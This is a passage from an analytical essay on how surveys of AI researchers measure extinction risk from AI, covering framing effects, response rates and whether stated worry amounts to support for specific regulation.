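Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objects that the survey asks people to speculate about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, what the AI could do, or when. AI Impacts has partly addressed the timing, since one of the 2023 questions sets a limit of 100 years, and its median answer was still 5%. The question about control of AI names a cause, but only in broad terms.

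Another part of the 2023 survey suggests that the missing mechanism matters. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. Grace and colleagues note that this trait is key to a prominent argument for extinction-level danger. A researcher can therefore give catastrophe a 5% chance while doubting one of the best-known accounts of how it would happen.

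The bundling of extinction with permanent disempowerment adds to the problem, since, as Grace concedes, the two outcomes may bring different causes to mind.

### Whether an answer is a settled belief

The best evidence against self-selection comes from people who had hardly thought about the subject, so their answers are harder to treat as considered opinions. The whole 2023 survey took a median of about 16 minutes, and respondents did not have to justify their numbers. Dietterich doubts that most of them did a careful risk analysis. Grace largely agrees. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and says the right response is often to study the question urgently and more thoroughly, not to act on the exact numbers. The two disagree mainly about whether the rough estimates are worth collecting in the meantime.

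*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay addressed to policymakers, calls such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". According to the essay, a reliable probability needs either a record of similar events or a trustworthy model. Scientists have both for asteroids, because they can work out how often large ones hit from thousands of observed small impacts, but they have neither for AI. Averaging many guesses cancels out individual errors but not errors that everyone shares, and people may go into AI research because they already believe that it will change the world. Even a survey with a 100% response rate would have that bias. But believing that AI is powerful can also make people hopeful, and respondents in 2022 gave good outcomes more probability than bad ones.

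AI Impacts' own experiments show large framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by how a question is worded rather than what it asks. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated the probability of HLMI by certain years, and the other half estimated how many years it would take to reach certain probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years, and the second group's after 17. The date for a 50% chance was 2047 when AI Impacts asked about machines outperforming people at every *task*, but 2116 when it asked about every *occupation*, although the two events are nearly the same.

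The answers about extinction look much steadier, with a median of 5% or 10% on every version of the question. But every version asked for a percentage, so comparing them cannot show whether asking for one raises the numbers.

A study by Karger and colleagues (2023) for the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that it might. They first asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, they gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller.

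Karger and colleagues changed both the format and the examples, so their result does not show which change lowered the answers. A percentage scale could raise estimates, but a list that includes very rare events could also lower them. They also tested members of the public, not AI researchers. In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be smaller in its main study, because the experts mostly had views already and the experienced forecasters were more used to probabilities. Those experts had debated the risks for months, and the AI specialists among them still gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100, though they too answered in percentages.

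Grace doubts that the finding undermines her survey. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001% would presumably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and it would be strange if the many people who answered 10% or 50% also had a tiny probability in mind. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate. If reflection usually led people to much smaller numbers, she would expect lower estimates from respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, but their estimates were similar or somewhat higher.

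Her point about accuracy is the strongest of these. The first argument holds only if each person has a real guess and merely struggles to write it down. The college graduates' answers suggest that many people have no such number until a question prompts one, in which case the question produced both the 2% and the 1 in 30 million. The comparison with people who had thought more about the subject is also hard to interpret, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, because worry may have led them to think about it. AI Impacts already varies its wording at random, so it could test the effect on researchers directly by giving some of them the "1 in X" format without examples, others the same format with examples, and the rest the usual percentage question.

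## Whether worry about extinction means support for binding rules

Even if every respondent meant exactly what they answered, an estimate of danger is not an opinion about law. People who cite the surveys in debates over regulation often merge five positions:

- The risk of a catastrophe from AI is not negligible.
- Research on AI safety deserves more priority.
- AI progress should be slower.
- Governments should regulate AI more.
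- The law should impose a specific duty, such as a license, an audit, a pause or liability for harm.

A researcher can hold any of these views without holding the next. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may want more safety research but expect regulators to make things worse. Someone who wants governments to do more may favor liability but oppose licensing.

### Safety research and the pace of progress

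The clearest majority in ESPAI is for giving AI safety research more priority. AI Impacts asked how much "society" should prioritize this research compared with now, and defined it as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of the 263 people who answered in 2022 wanted it prioritized more, up from 49% in 2016. In 2023, 70% of 1,329 did. But a government can pay for research without requiring anything of AI companies, so an opponent of regulation could easily have given the same answer.

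In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Faster progress was chosen by 39% (23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster"), slower progress by 35% (30% "somewhat slower" and 5% "much slower"), and the current speed by 27%. In the same survey, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress was in that 58%, about two in five of the group did not want to slow down.

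AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That makes slowing down more attractive than it would be in practice, because respondents did not have to worry about careful developers falling behind careless ones. A law in one country cannot guarantee that all projects would slow down equally. On the other hand, the question did not mention laws, so a respondent who wanted fast progress could also want strict safety rules.

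Worried researchers can also think that other people worry too much. In 2023, 55% of the 671 people who answered another ESPAI question attributed concerns about future AI risks "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a small survey of 111 AI experts in which 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. Field also asked when to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible", and found little consensus.

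### Two surveys that asked about regulation

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 press sheet included a 36% figure for a "nuclear-level catastrophe", which comes from a survey that also asked about regulation. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. When asked whether governments should regulate the development and deployment of NLP systems, 41% agreed and 59% disagreed. Michael and colleagues intended this as a weak statement, in favor of any regulation at all, and concluded that the respondents were generally skeptical.

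They also measured how strongly answers to different questions were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. They list the 20 strongest correlations between questions from different parts of the survey, which range in size from 0.28 to 0.43. The list does not include the correlation between the questions on catastrophe and regulation, so it can be no stronger than about 0.28. Whether a respondent considered catastrophe plausible was therefore a poor guide to whether they wanted regulation.

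This evidence is unusually direct but comes from a narrow group. The results cover 327 people, about 5% of the researchers whom Michael and colleagues wanted to reach, and 37% had heard about the survey through Twitter. Some respondents asked whether "regulated" included general laws on matters such as data privacy. The survey also took place before the release of ChatGPT, when far fewer people used the systems in question.

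Advocates can cite a more recent and more favorable result from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, explain that Pew listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, some of them on policy and ethics. Between August and October 2024 it surveyed 1,013 of these experts who lived in the United States. Pew asked them to think about the use of AI in the country and to say whether they were "more concerned that the U.S. government will" do too much or too little. The full results are in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025):

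| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| "Go too far regulating its use" | 28% | 21% |
| "Not go far enough regulating its use" | 56% | 58% |
| Not sure | 16% | 21% |

Twice as many experts in Pew's survey feared too little regulation as feared too much. Pew cautions that the figures represent only the experts who responded. Its question was about which outcome worried people more, not how much regulation they wanted. Someone who favors a few modest rules but expects Congress to pass none would choose "not go far enough".

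The fear of too little regulation, which 56% of the experts shared, also doesn't seem to depend on fear of extinction. Only 20% of the same experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, so at least 36% feared too little regulation without rating major harm that likely. Other concerns could explain their view, since 70% of the experts were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% about biased decisions.

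In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), 53% of experts also had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Experts at universities were much more likely than those in business to distrust companies (60% against 39%), but the two groups held similar views of the government.

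### Why only 3% named extinction as their main worry

Skeptics can cite a much smaller number than "half" from a University College London survey. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in June and July 2024 to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. They sorted 3,718 answers by topic, and only 3.4% were about existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. They had separate topics for aligning AI with human values or keeping it under control (4.0%) and for disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these make up at most 8.4% of answers, since one answer could fall under several topics.

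This is compatible with ESPAI's 5% median. A researcher who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction has a 5% chance can name misinformation as the main worry in one survey and answer 5% in the other. Homeowners may worry most about the mortgage and still insure the house against fire. But the small share who named extinction adds to doubts about how firmly respondents hold the 5% estimate. A 5% chance of everyone dying is a greater expected harm than most others on the list, so one might expect more people to name it if they had thought the number through.

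O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 87% of respondents believed AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while 9% believed the risks are greater. Someone can believe the benefits are greater and still support regulation, just as most people think medicines do more good than harm and still want the government to test them.

Answers to two other questions are closer to support for legal rules. Two thirds of respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should bear responsibility for their real-world impacts, though the question did not specify whether that responsibility is moral or legal. Respondents also said what data companies should be allowed to train on. Only one in four would allow training on any publicly available text or images, while more than 65% wanted to require either the creator's explicit permission or a way to opt out. Support for explicit permission was almost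 as high in industry (43%) as in universities (47%). Most respondents were thus willing to restrict AI companies when the restriction was concrete, but this restriction protects writers and artists and does not address extinction. Most also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, which would be hard to combine with a license that limits who may have a dangerous model.

The survey's response rate is disputed because the two sides count different people. The London team invited 99,516 researchers, of whom 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3%). O'Donovan and colleagues give the rate as 7.6%. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace gives it as 4% and compares it with 15% for ESPAI 2023. But her 15% includes everyone who answered any question, and 14% reached the last one. If the same stage is compared in both surveys, ESPAI's rate was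 two to three times as high, not almost four times as Grace's figures imply. The London team offered no payment and assumes some self-selection in its results.

### What developers should do and what the law should require

An older survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, shows how support for a safety practice can be mistaken for support for a law. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported in *New Survey* in June 2023 that 51 of the 92 experts GovAI contacted in AI companies, universities and civil society had responded to its 50 statements. Of those who responded, 98% agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should commission outside audits before deploying powerful models. On average, 85% agreed with each statement. GovAI chose the experts for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so they do not represent AI researchers in general.

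Each statement describes what "AGI labs should" do. An executive can agree that labs should commission audits and still oppose a law requiring them, for example because it might lock in testing methods that will soon be outdated. Lab employees agreed with the practices more strongly, on average, than academics did. Among the few statements that involved the state, reporting accidents to state bodies and other labs ranked 10th of the 50 by average agreement, but registering large training runs with the state ranked 43rd and notifying it before deployment ranked 46th. The last two still had more support than opposition.

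*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports the views of about 250 AI researchers on future systems that might have experiences. On a scale where 0 is neutral, average agreement was 0.79 that developers should adopt safeguards now, but −0.09 that governments should pass regulation now. The researchers opposed a ban (−0.91), but they were even more opposed to governments never regulating (−1.17). They clearly distinguished between what developers should do and what governments should require, though the subject is far from extinction and the numbers do not apply to it.

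The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran the survey that comes closest to a vote on a pause. It surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms are in place, but 82% thought artificial general intelligence should be under public control if private companies develop it. Public control could be a heavier intervention than a temporary pause, so a single scale from "for regulation" to "against regulation" does not describe these researchers well.

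| Survey | Who answered | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2022 and 2023 | authors at major AI venues | priority of safety research | 68% and 70% wanted more |
| ESPAI 2023 | authors at major AI venues | pace of progress | 35% slower, 39% faster |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | language-processing researchers | any government regulation | 41% in favor |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | US experts | too much or too little regulation | 56% feared too little |
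| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | authors of AI papers | limits on training data | over 65% in favor |
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | selected governance experts | audits as a practice | 98% in favor |
| AAAI, 2025 | 475 respondents | a halt until safety mechanisms exist | 70% against |

None of these publications reports what researchers thought of a named bill, such as SB 1047 or the RAISE Act.

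### An argument that needs no majority for regulation

Advocates can accept all of this and still make their strongest argument, that a 5% chance of catastrophe would justify rules whatever researchers think of regulation. A town council can act on a geologist's estimate of landslide risk even if the geologist has no opinion on building codes. The airplane and asteroid comparisons of 2023 relied on the same reasoning.

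In its simplest form, the argument is that a rule is worth having if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the rule, *r* is the share of that probability the rule would remove, *L* is the loss, and *C* is the cost of the rule, including any benefits of AI that it delays. Suppose *p* is 5% and a rule would remove a tenth of it, so that the risk falls to 4.5%. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the rule saves 40 million lives on average (0.05 × 0.1 × 8 billion). Few regulations cost anything close to that. The researchers' own policy preferences do not appear in the formula at all.

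The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay calls such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", object to the estimate of *p*. Their objection matters more here than for the survey itself, because the formula multiplies any error in *p* by an enormous loss. If *p* were 1 in 30 million, the public's median answer in the "1 in X" format, the same rule would save about 27 lives on average instead of 40 million.

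An advocate could reply that *p* need not be near 5%. At 0.01%, the rule would still save 80,000 lives on average. But if almost any probability is enough, the argument also applies to other imaginable disasters, and it can be used against regulation too. An opponent could claim a 0.01% chance that the same rule delays an AI system that would have prevented a deadly pandemic. To choose between such claims, a legislator needs a reason to believe one probability over another, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that reason is missing.

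Grace argues that policy always rests on guesses, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks unreliable numbers are a reason to do nothing. A government that leaves AI unregulated is also guessing that the danger is small or that rules would not reduce it enough, and it has no record of past catastrophes to support that guess either. But her argument does not show that 5% is the right guess. She advises studying the danger further, which is much closer to an argument for safety research than for licensing.

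The other objection is that technical expertise is not expertise in law. Grace and colleagues concede part of it, writing that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and may lack expertise in non-technical factors. A machine-learning researcher may know whether an audit could detect a dangerous capability, but other people are better placed to judge whether companies would comply, courts would enforce the rule or developers would move abroad. This objection barely weakens the argument from a small probability, which relies on researchers only to estimate the danger. It is a bigger problem for skeptics who cite the 59% of language researchers who disagreed with regulation, or the 70% in the AAAI survey who opposed a halt, as expert findings about policy.

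The argument is incomplete without values for *r* and *C*, which differ from one duty to another. None of the surveys estimates how much any rule would reduce the risk, and the experts in Pew's survey who doubted the government's ability to regulate would presumably put *r* low. Requiring companies to report accidents costs little and helps with smaller harms too, so it can be worthwhile even if *p* is far below 5%. A long pause would delay benefits that most researchers expect from AI, so it is much harder to justify without confidence in the 5% figure. Doubts about that figure therefore weaken the case for the moratorium in the 2023 pause letter far more than the case for the published safety plans that New York now requires.
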